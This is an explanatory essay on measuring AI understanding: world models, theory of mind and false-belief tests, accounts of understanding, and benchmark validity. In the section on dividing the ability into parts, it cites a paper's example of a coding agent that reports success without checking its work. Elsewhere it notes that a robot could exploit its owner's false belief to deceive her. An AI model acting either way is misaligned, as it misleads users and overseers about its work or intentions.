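# Measuring whether an AI system understands its environment and other agents

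## What does it mean to test whether an AI system understands its surroundings?

An AI system that acts in the world, whether it moves a robot's arm or clicks through a website, has to predict how things will change, with and without its own actions, and what the people and other machines around it will do. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have built tests for both kinds of prediction, and they usually call what they are testing for "understanding". *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues) divides the rival accounts of understanding into those based on what a system can do and those based on what it has inside it. The tests share a vocabulary that does not depend on which account is right.

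For example, a household robot is cooking rice for its owner in a covered pot. The robot can see only the lid, but the rice keeps cooking. While the owner was out, the owner's brother, visiting with a small child, moved the kitchen knives from the drawer beside the stove to a high shelf. The owner does not know this. To be useful, the robot must expect the rice to keep cooking when nobody is looking at it and the owner to look for the knives in the drawer.

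### Predicting the pot

The *environment* is everything the robot observes and acts on. Its *state* at any moment includes how hot the burner is, how much water the pot holds and where the knives are. When the robot takes an *action*, such as turning down the heat or simply waiting, the environment passes into a new state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For example, the probability that the pot boils over in the next minute might be 30% if the robot waits with the heat on high, and 1% if it turns the heat down.

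The robot never sees the whole state, which is called *partial observation*. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses the standard mathematical treatment, in which the system keeps a "belief", a probability for each state the environment might be in. A common way to update the belief is to apply the transition function to the old probabilities, then correct the result using what the system observes.

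Suppose the robot knows the water was not boiling when the lid went on, and its transition function gives a 50% chance that the water is boiling after five minutes on high heat. The robot's estimate rises from 0 to 50% before it looks at the pot. It then looks and sees steam at the rim. If steam shows nine times in ten when the water is boiling and one time in ten when it is not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. Knowing that a covered pot keeps cooking means being able to make the first update, which uses only the elapsed time and the heat. A robot that could make only the second would treat the pot as unchanged until something visible happened.

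The robot's *world model* is whatever inside it lets it make such forecasts, including forecasts about the results of its own actions. The term is used loosely. Chu and colleagues note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, while someone who trains agents asks whether it improves their performance, so two papers can both report progress without having comparable results. A system that acts uses its world model to plan. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI research group, describes one way to do this. The model predicts what would happen under several candidate actions, a second component scores each predicted future, and the system carries out only the first step of the best plan before it observes its surroundings again and replans.

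How well the robot performs is a separate question from how it does the task. Performance is usually measured by *regret*, the reward or success the robot loses compared with the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If the best possible policy would serve 95 good dinners in 100, with power cuts accounting for the rest, and this robot serves 80, its regret is 15 dinners. The raw score of 80 doesn't account for the kitchen's conditions, so it would overstate the robot's ability where nothing can go wrong and understate it where the power fails every other night.

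By *observing* enough pots, a robot can learn that a rattling lid is good evidence that the water is boiling. Chu and colleagues liken this kind of learning to what the philosopher David Hume called constant conjunction, a record of which events occur together without an account of why. Predicting the effect of an *intervention* is harder, because an intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. If the robot shakes the lid of a cold pot, the lid rattles but the water stays cold, so the rattling is no longer evidence of boiling. A robot that had learned only the correlation might shake the lid to try to boil the water. Statisticians and computer scientists have a formal calculus for working out when observations alone can answer a question about interventions.

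A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Suppose the rice burned tonight, and we ask whether it would have burned if the robot had turned down the heat after ten minutes. To answer, the robot has to keep what it can infer about this evening, change only the heat, and rerun the evening in its model. Turning down the heat saves the rice nine evenings in ten, but the state of the pan suggests that the owner poured in too little water tonight, so the rice might have burned anyway. No experiment can check the answer directly, because nobody can repeat the evening with only the heat changed. Chen and colleagues note that the philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to this ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions.

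### Predicting the owner

The owner is also part of the environment, but unlike the pot, she has beliefs, and what she does next depends on where she thinks the knives are. A robot that had only a perfect record of the objects in the kitchen would expect her to reach for the high shelf, even if she thought the knives were somewhere else.

To model her correctly, the robot needs to attribute to her a *goal*, something she wants to bring about (chopping an onion), and a *belief*, something she takes to be true (the knives are in the drawer). This everyday sense of "belief" differs from the robot's own table of probabilities, although a tester may well want to know whether that table contains an entry for what she believes. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to agents and to predict their behaviour from them. The phrase comes from Premack and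 Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming they exist lets one predict what others will do.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four half-minute videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. In one, the bananas hung from the ceiling; in another, a box weighted with cement blocks stood in the way. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. All three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

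Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the man wanted, but they conceded that this experiment could not settle it. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in his place. The experiment also could not show whether she kept track of his beliefs. The man in the tapes was not mistaken about anything, so an animal that tracked only his goal and the real situation could do just as well.

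A *false-belief test* closes that gap by having the subject predict what someone with a false belief will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first influential one for children in 1983. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it for use with autistic children, and their version became the standard (Bloom and German, 2000). In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The right answer is the basket, but a child who considers only where the marble is will say the box. The example of the owner and her knives has the same structure.

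According to Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds got both of two such stories right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) later pooled 178 studies and found the same shift from below chance to above it during the preschool years, across countries and variants of the task. Young children score below chance because they consistently name the place where the object really is rather than guessing, which suggests that they are answering a question about the world instead of the one they were asked.

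A single answer on a false-belief task is weak evidence of whether a child understands false belief. Bloom and German stress that the child must also follow two characters through a story, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember where the object used to be, so a child who understands false belief may still fail because of poor memory. Experimenters therefore add control questions, such as where the object is now and where it was at first. Wellman and colleagues excluded conditions in which fewer than 60% of the children could answer these questions. A child can also pass by luck, because guessing between two hiding places gives the right answer half the time.

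Understanding goals also doesn't guarantee understanding beliefs. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the research on chimpanzees thirty years after the study of Sarah. They found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence at that date that they understand false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still calls it doubtful that apes understand false beliefs. A robot could likewise recognize that its owner wants a knife but be unable to predict where she will look for one.

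### Why measure it

Counting the good dinners isn't enough, because the count covers only dinners the robot has already cooked, mostly on the same stove and for the same person. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that people constantly face this problem with one another. A patient choosing a doctor or a passenger boarding a plane needs someone who will stay competent in unfamiliar conditions, but has at most a small sample of past performance to judge by, most of it routine. They propose that the concept of understanding arose as a shortcut, because someone who shows signs of understanding a subject will probably cope when conditions are no longer normal.

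This is a hypothesis about what the concept of understanding is for. It does not establish that any given test of an AI system predicts how the system will behave in new conditions, so that has to be checked for each test. The signs of understanding may also differ between people and AI systems. Among people, a clear explanation is quick evidence of competence, but Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained only for predictive accuracy to drift towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to read. A test that asks such a system to explain itself could miss the understanding it has.

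Such testing still meets a practical need. Chen and colleagues observe that people often discover the limits of AI systems only after a failure with real consequences, and they cite errors in healthcare and legal decisions. The problem is worse with human behaviour, because so much of what people do is rare. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) contrasts theory of mind with systems that forecast a person's path from earlier paths and cannot explain why the person took it. Such a system might learn that the owner walks from the fridge to the drawer, but it would be of little use on the evening she smells smoke. Cuzzolin thinks that a model of her wants and fears could cope with that evening, but he asks, without answering, how a model built from observation can extend to situations the machine never observed.

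Another, less comfortable reason to measure theory of mind is that it can be used to deceive as readily as to help. In Wimmer and Perner's stories, after the search question, the character with the false belief wanted either to mislead a rival or to inform a friend, and the children had to say where he would send each of them. Children who had identified his belief correctly also got this right 85% of the time. They said he would send his friend to the old, empty place and his rival to the new one, accidentally telling the rival the truth. Predicting either action required the same understanding of what he believed.

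*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use" in a sense, because manipulation and deception require it and so does helping people cooperate. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about systems that model their users to explain themselves, discusses how the same techniques can support lies. A robot that knows its owner is wrong about the knives can tell her or exploit her mistake. A high score on a false-belief test shows that the robot has the ability that both require, but finding out which it will do requires a different test.

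### Having an understanding and acquiring one

If the robot's owner replaces her old stove with an induction hob that boils water in half the time, the robot's world model becomes inaccurate even though nothing in the robot has changed. Chu and colleagues distinguish a system that runs a fixed model forward, however far and however well, from one that revises its model when its predictions keep failing. They require the second kind of system to trace the failure to a cause, keep the correction for later use, and check that the correction has not broken something else.

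Current AI systems don't necessarily keep a correction. Fung and colleagues explain that a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once the system is in use. Unless somebody retrains the network, what the robot learns about the hob on Tuesday must be stored in a temporary working memory or an external set of notes. If both are erased, the robot will overcook the rice again on Wednesday. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a machine understands something to specify the system as well as the thing understood. This matters here because the network alone and the network with its notes can get different results on the same test.

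People also change, and more often than objects like stoves do. The owner finds the knives, starts checking the shelf first, and perhaps stops trusting her brother with the kitchen. Cuzzolin's first principle for a machine theory of mind is that it should keep updating from experience, because humans build theirs over years of dealing with others. He expects a method to fail if it learns once and then stops.

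A researcher can test what a system already understands in one session. To test whether it can acquire an understanding, the researcher has to put it somewhere unfamiliar, measure it more than once, and record how much evidence it used between measurements. Suppose one robot correctly predicts how a new hob will behave 70 times in 100 on the first evening and does no better a month later, while another improves from 50 to 98. A researcher who tested them only on the first evening would recommend the first robot, even though the second would be more accurate within a month.

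## What counts as understanding?

Two scientists can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the entry for that time from a finite table of measured falls. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to calculate the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%.

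EQUATION loses points because its formula ignores air resistance. It predicts 19.6 metres for a two-second fall, but a real ball might fall only 19.2 metres, and LOOK-UP's table would hold the real figure. But if nobody timed a fall of 2.37 seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry to return.

In the example, Dr Benchmark thinks that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scores higher. Dr Decode thinks that EQUATION does, because of how it works. Running the test again wouldn't help, since they already agree on the scores and disagree about what understanding is. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. S understands T because of what S has inside it on a *model-based* account, and because of what S can do on an *ability-based* account.

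### What the system has inside

A model-based account favours EQUATION, which contains the rule that doubling the time quadruples the distance. Somebody could work out roughly the same rule from LOOK-UP's table, but nothing in LOOK-UP does so.

EQUATION's rule is not quite true, because real objects fall through air. Some philosophers argue that idealizations like this one, or like frictionless planes, help people understand the world although they are false, while others reply that the false part never helps. Henk de Regt takes the first view. According to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, his account of understanding requires neither truth nor subjective awareness, and he and his colleagues have begun working on whether one benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both humans and machines.

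Model-based accounts are hard to apply in practice because it is difficult to find out what a system has inside it. EQUATION is one line long, but a neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers usually have to infer what these represent from correlations or from the network's performance. Chen and colleagues call such evidence indirect at best and warn that the techniques can be unreliable.

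Even a correct model may not affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Similarly, the household robot might store the fact that its owner thinks the knives are in the drawer, but never use it when deciding what to do. One reply is to count a model only if it affects behaviour, as some definitions of a world model already require. But Chen and colleagues ask whether this condition adds an ability-based requirement to a model-based account.

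### What the system can do

An ability-based account can rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP despite LOOK-UP's higher score, because the ability to predict falls covers more than the falls on one test. Suppose LOOK-UP's table covers 83 of the 100 times on the original test but only 20 of the 100 on a new test. LOOK-UP's score drops to 20%, while EQUATION's stays near 76% if air resistance matters about as much as before. The tester can then conclude, without looking inside either program, that EQUATION has the better grasp of falling objects.

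This is close to how AI researchers use benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that people who test a system on reasoning problems usually want to know whether it can reason in general, so they include problems unlike those in its training data. Researchers also differ over which abilities understanding includes. Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, for example, propose separate tests of prediction, achieving goals, explanation and re-creating the thing understood.

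It is hard to know how far an observed success extends. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Testing it on a feather falling in air would help to decide, but some cases will always remain untested. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to look inside the system, because its inner workings may show which untested cases it can handle.

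A score can also be too low because the test's format hides something the system can do, or too high because its developers tuned it to a well-known benchmark. Testers usually counter tuning by changing the questions in ways that should not affect the answers. For instance, painting the ball red should not change the predicted distance. But the tester has to know that colour is irrelevant and air resistance is not, which requires a view of how falling works. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts therefore converge in practice.

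### The Chinese Room and the giant table

A large enough table would pass the test with new times. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with such a table for conversation, containing every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and replies with the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

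In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. If he is right, Block's example need not refute an ability-based account.

Nobody could build the machine for long conversations. If each of 50 turns allowed 100 sensible replies, the table would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but the size of the table matters for testing. A system may do well on a few hundred published questions because it has seen the answers, but it can't do well in long, open-ended conversation just by looking up whole conversations.

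A year earlier, the philosopher John Searle (1980) described a related case in *Minds, brains, and programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives Chinese symbols, and follows English instructions for choosing symbols to send back. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If his argument works, it counts against EQUATION as well as LOOK-UP, since both only follow rules for manipulating symbols.

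According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole room, including the instructions, does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Part of this dispute is about whether S is the man or the whole room.

### History, experience and the meaning of a score

Some philosophers add requirements about where a model or ability came from. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex through months of conversation. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left the therapist in the same internal state. Many people would say that it understands only the Alex it has talked to. Since its model and abilities fit both patients equally well, the difference must come from its history. A history of real measurements might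 support the claim that LOOK-UP understands the falls in its table, but Chen and colleagues think it would be too generous to say that it understands gravity.

Others require experience, particularly for understanding people. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she probably means that the girl has never felt it, since the girl can already use the word correctly. Chen and colleagues mention a weaker possibility, that feeling love is the only way to acquire a good model of it. In that case, the understanding would be the model itself. Nobody can currently test whether a machine meets the requirement of experience, because there is no accepted way to measure experience.

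The same system can count as understanding on one of these accounts and not on another. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found internal layers that correspond to the key features of anxiety. Dr A reports excellent benchmark scores, Dr E describes the system's training and its interactions with the world, and Dr P considers whether it has ever felt anxious. All four could have their facts right and still reach different conclusions. Whether a hospital may use the system as a therapist might depend on the outcome of the debate.

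Dr A's scores mean different things to the others. On an ability-based account, scores on a broad enough set of tasks could measure understanding directly, as a marathon time measures how fast someone ran. But on a model-based account, they can only be evidence of what is inside the system, as a marathon time is only evidence about the health of the runner's heart. Designing a separate benchmark for each account would not remove this difference, because every benchmark measures performance.

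A test score can also be better evidence of understanding in people than in machines. Law graduates who do well on a bar exam usually know the relevant law and can apply it to new cases, but an AI system might get the same score without being able to apply the law to new cases.

Chen and colleagues suggest choosing between the accounts according to what the system is for. For a tool, performance may matter most. Someone who studies a chess program to learn how it wins will care more about its internal workings. For an AI therapist or companion, history and experience may matter too.

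### Is a world model enough?

A model-based account of understanding still needs a standard for what kind of model is good enough. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model is not sufficient for human-level understanding. They use the term for an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

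The first example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer built from spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. An operator lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first one. The falling dominoes test possible divisors, and a row called the "divisor stretch" falls if one is found. Because 641 is prime, that row stays standing. A model that tracked every domino could explain why a particular domino in the row never fell only by the fact that its neighbours never fell, and the same goes for theirs, whereas the useful explanation is that 641 is prime.

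The example counts against a model that contains only dominoes, but knowing about primes also changes what one can do. Someone who knew what the machine was for could say at once that the divisor stretch would fall for 642 dominoes, because 642 is even, and could make the same prediction about an electronic machine that did the same job. The domino-by-domino model would have to simulate the whole cascade and would be no help with the electronic machine. A tester could therefore detect the difference by asking about a new machine, so the example is less of a problem for an ability-based account.

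Gupta and Pruthi's second example is mathematical proof. Don Zagier's one-sentence proof shows that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof uses all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). For any such prime, an ingenious rule pairs up all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up triples, but because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, so its y and z are equal. For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

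A reader can check every step without seeing why anyone would have thought of those triples. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that most people who study a proof also want to know why its steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model of the proof would track the steps but not capture why they were chosen or ordered that way. They illustrate what is missing with a list of abilities from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, which includes picking out the key step, explaining why a step was a natural one to try, and outlining the overall strategy. A tester could examine every ability on the list directly.

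Their last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Someone could picture the electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed this to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. In the philosopher Karl Popper's view, that person would not understand the theory as a solution to a problem. This judgment relies on a demanding standard for understanding a theory, and a system could fail to meet it and still predict the frequencies correctly.

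One reply is to let world models include abstract facts, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the idea impossible to refute, because whenever a world model seemed to fall short, its defenders could add another abstract fact. That is a fair objection to adding facts after a failure, but it has less force where an experiment can show whether a system has learned an abstract regularity, as experiments can for simple arithmetic.

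### Systematic understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reports such an experiment as part of a case for "systematic understanding", a proposal that combines the model-based and ability-based accounts. A system has it when four conditions hold:

- Some part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
- The model tracks the property in question without memorizing it.
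- Stable links connect the model to the target, such as a rule that one input stands for seconds and the output for metres.
- The system itself can use the model to derive approximately correct predictions.

Freeborn explains memorization in terms of compression. A rule, H, compresses a set of data, D, if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description. The left side is the length of the rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Storing 10,000 falls in a table takes 10,000 distances. With EQUATION's formula, one needs a single line and 10,000 small corrections for air resistance, which take fewer digits. Doubling the number of falls doubles the table but leaves the formula unchanged. LOOK-UP therefore has no systematic understanding despite its higher score, while EQUATION has some if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose.

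Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, because a system can compress its data with a bad rule. For example, an image classifier might recognize an animal by its usual background. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which the tester changes features that should not affect the answer and checks whether the predictions stay roughly the same.

In Freeborn's experiment, a small neural network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, leaving roughly 5,100 unseen. The network soon got nearly all of the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Storing the training examples would not have given it the answers to these pairs.

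Freeborn also found that the network's scores for the possible answers followed the pattern expected if they depended only on the sum of the two numbers. That is weaker evidence, because a complete table of correct answers would show much the same dependence. Stronger evidence comes from the unseen pairs and from an earlier analysis by Nanda and colleagues, who looked inside a similar network and found that it added by combining rotations. For much of the network's training, the evidence was against its having an abstract rule, and nobody had to credit it with one to rescue a theory.

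Two of Freeborn's other examples are less convincing. In the first, a network was trained on the values of a function at points in space, and a separate procedure used the numbers it produced to build the surface of a doughnut and count its single hole. The network had been given no information about holes. Freeborn's conditions exclude analysis that only the investigator carries out, yet the paper treats the surface-building step as the investigator's tool in one place and as part of the system in another. In the second example, a system learned from Tycho Brahe's observations that the orbit of Mars has an eccentricity (a measure of how far it departs from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn had built the elliptical shape into the system, and concedes that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network. A version without the ellipse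 learned only two curves, for the planet's longitude and latitude over time. The remaining example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello.

Freeborn thinks that most neural networks end up closer to the two curves than to the ellipse. According to the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, networks learn real regularities, but as a patchwork of rules that each work in some region rather than a few principles that work everywhere. Training rewards correct answers, so a network that gets enough of them from a patchwork has little pressure to find anything simpler. The addition network found its general rule when training also penalized large internal values, which favours simple solutions. Freeborn says that networks trained on this task without that penalty keep memorizing indefinitely.

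The paper mostly sets aside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Freeborn thinks researchers should first ask whether these models understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply Chen and colleagues' framework to these models and note that a system could have understanding on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one. They also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot understand anything. They point out that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

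Keller and Eisenmann add that understanding comes in degrees, so a single failure doesn't show that a system has none. If Freeborn is right about the patchwork, a single average can also hide where a system succeeds and where it fails. One program might predict 76% of falls correctly, whatever their length. Another might predict every fall under three seconds correctly but only 52% of longer ones, and it would also score 76% on a test with equal numbers of each. Someone who needs to predict only short falls should choose the second program, but couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

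## Into which parts can the ability be divided, and what makes a test of each part sound?

One overall score cannot show which part of a system's understanding is missing, so researchers have looked for ways to test the parts separately. In *About Understanding* (2016), Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues proposed four tests that could apply to any subject. A system that understands something should be able to predict it, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and re-create it.

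Thórisson and colleagues regard prediction as the crudest evidence, because a system can often predict from correlations alone, as a robot might predict boiling from a rattling lid. Achieving a goal usually requires knowledge of causes, but there may be a loophole, as when a robot told to keep a pot from boiling over leaves the stove off. An explanation should reveal the causes directly. Re-creation is perhaps the strongest evidence, because anything missing from the system's model will also be missing from the copy. They want a thorough tester to use all four, since using fewer can make a system look better or worse than it is.

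### Four tests of one circuit

Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), show how the tests would work on a *full adder*, a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, A, B and C. It outputs the total as two binary digits, X and Y. X, the ones digit, is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and Y, the twos digit, is 1 when at least two are. The inputs affect the outputs only after a delay, so the AI system also has to reason about time.

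The paper doesn't specify how long the delays are. Suppose that R, a point inside the circuit, is 1 if exactly one of A and B was 1 one second earlier. Another point, S, copies the value C had two seconds earlier. X is 1 if exactly one of R and S was 1 three seconds earlier. X at second 9 therefore depends on A and B at second 5 and on C at second 4.

In a prediction test, the tester reveals some variables at certain times and asks about others. If the tester reveals A and B at second 5 and C at second 4, then asks for X at second 9, the system has the values of all the relevant causes and can deduce X. If A is 1 and B and C are 0, X must be 1. The system could memorize the eight combinations of inputs, but it would still have to identify which times matter.

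Working from effects back to causes is called *abduction*, and it may have no certain answer. Suppose the inputs stay fixed until the outputs settle, and all eight input combinations are equally likely. The tester reveals that X is 1 and asks for C. Four combinations make X equal to 1, and C is 1 in two of them, so even someone who understands the adder perfectly can only give C a 50% chance of being 1. If the tester also reveals that Y is 1, all three inputs must be 1, including C. Bieger and Thórisson suggest revealing enough to leave one correct answer. They also warn that a system with an accurate model may fail because it can't reason backwards.

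The tester can also reveal one output and ask about the other. When Y is 0, at most one input is 1, and X is 1 in three of the four remaining input combinations. A system could answer by reasoning back to the inputs and then forward to X, or it could have noticed that X is 1 in 75% of cases where Y is 0, without knowing that the circuit has inputs. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the system understands the circuit.

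In the goal test, everything starts at 0, and the system must make X equal 1 before second 10. It can set A and B, but it can only observe C. Another point in the circuit, Q, must stay at 0, which rules out some ways of setting A and B. To make X equal 1 at second 9, the system needs exactly one of R and S to be 1 at second 6. S will copy the value C had at second 4, so the system checks C then and has one second to respond. If C was 0, it turns on either A or B, and if C was 1, it leaves both off.

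Failure doesn't always show a lack of understanding. If C reached S instantly, an opponent who controlled C could wait to see what the system did with A and B, then set C so that R and S always matched and X never became 1. The system's regret would be zero, because the best possible policy would fail too.

For the explanation test, suppose that A was already 1, B has just become 1, and a part of the circuit that needs both switches on. When asked why, the system should name B, because B changed. Listing the state of every wire would not count as an explanation. The tester can then ask for more detail, moving from logic gates down to electronic components, to find how detailed the system's model is. In 2017, Bieger and Thórisson wrote that virtually no AI system could explain itself in this way. Chatbots now readily produce explanations, but they have been trained on many written by people,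 so a fluent answer about a standard circuit is weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been in 2017.

Their example for re-creation is simpler than the adder. The system gets one AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and three NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1. It has to build an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The solution is to reverse both inputs, put them through the AND gate, and reverse the result. In the matching test for the adder, the system would get gates and delays and have to build a circuit that behaves like the adder.

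### Other ways to divide it

The four tests distinguish between the things a system can do with its understanding, but they don't specify what it should understand. A tester could use all four on the pot and never ask about the owner. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) instead list seven things that an AI agent's world model should contain, including a model of causes and a model of other agents. They acknowledge that the seven overlap. For instance, knowing what a tool does is a kind of causal knowledge.

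The paper's proposed tests do not follow this list, but score five features of the agent's conduct over a whole task, such as whether it keeps track of earlier steps and changes its approach after a failure. In the paper's example, a coding agent corrects a mistake in a program, accidentally reintroduces it in a later edit, and reports success without checking. Each step might look reasonable by itself, and an overall score would show only that the agent failed. The five scores would show that the failure came from memory, planning and control. But if an agent failed because it misjudged what its user believed, none of the five scores would show that. The paper reports no measured scores.

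Chu and colleagues grade world models by how they predict. A *Predictor* forecasts one step ahead, and a *Simulator* chains such steps together. Errors accumulate, so a model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets all 100 steps in a chain right only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. A Simulator's predictions must also change sensibly when someone changes the planned actions, and they must obey the laws of the domain. An *Evolver* can revise its own model as well.

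Chu and colleagues apply these levels in four domains, which differ in how a tester can check a prediction. A physics engine can check many predictions about colliding objects, and running a program can check a prediction about what it does. Checking a scientific prediction may require an experiment. Social predictions are harder to check because people's beliefs about a situation can change it. If enough people expect a shop to run out of rice, they may buy it all. Chu and colleagues treat planning as a separate matter, so even a high level on this scale would not show that a system can achieve goals. For example, a weather model can be a Simulator without choosing any actions.

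*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with the full range of human cognition. The framework has ten faculties. It puts knowledge of causes and everyday physics under memory, reasoning about them under problem solving, and theory of mind under social cognition. This separates a robot that doesn't know that a covered pot keeps cooking from one that knows this but fails to use it. It also means that no single score shows how well a system understands its surroundings. By design, the framework measures only what a system accomplishes, not how, so it cannot settle whether the system has the right internal model.

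| Division | Parts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thórisson and colleagues | Prediction, achieving goals, explanation, re-creation | Which subjects a system should understand |
| Upreti and colleagues | Facts, tools, the environment's responses, the system's own abilities, other agents, the user's task, causes | A separate score for each component |
| Chu and colleagues | Predictor, Simulator and Evolver, each in the physical, digital, social and scientific domains | Choosing actions, and explaining anything except the model's own failures |
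| Burnell and colleagues | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving, social cognition | How the system produces its answers, and any combined score for understanding the environment |

Benchmarks that use unfamiliar games make yet another division, into exploring, working out the goal, modelling the game and planning.

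### Measuring the right thing

A test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

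A question may also require other abilities, as false-belief tests require memory. A robot could correctly predict where its owner will look for the knives but fail the question because it gave the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these other abilities separately, as control questions do in children's false-belief tests, and allowing another attempt when the format is wrong.

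Results also vary by chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results. If one system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78, a new set of questions could easily reverse their order. Burnell and colleagues add that the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

### Ruling out shortcuts

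A system may also pass a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. In the Carnegie Mellon master's thesis *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering*, Jacob Thompson (2026) argues that language models often learn only the minimum computation a task requires, which may be much less than the task seems to require. Thompson studied questions about places a system has moved through and sorted them by the simplest method that would answer them.

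Some questions require only *selection*, which means finding the right image. A robot that has toured the kitchen can report the colour of the pot by selection alone. To say what is near the stove, it may need *clustering*, which combines observations from the same area. To say how many knives there are, it needs *propagation*, which carries information forward and updates it, because it must remember which knives it has already counted.

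Thompson found that prominent benchmarks mostly test selection. On three recordings of a campus, each several hours long, a leading model did well on selection but very poorly on propagation. It improved greatly when a separate procedure had it build and consult a structured memory. The model could evidently do much of the necessary reasoning, but had trouble keeping track of the situation unaided.

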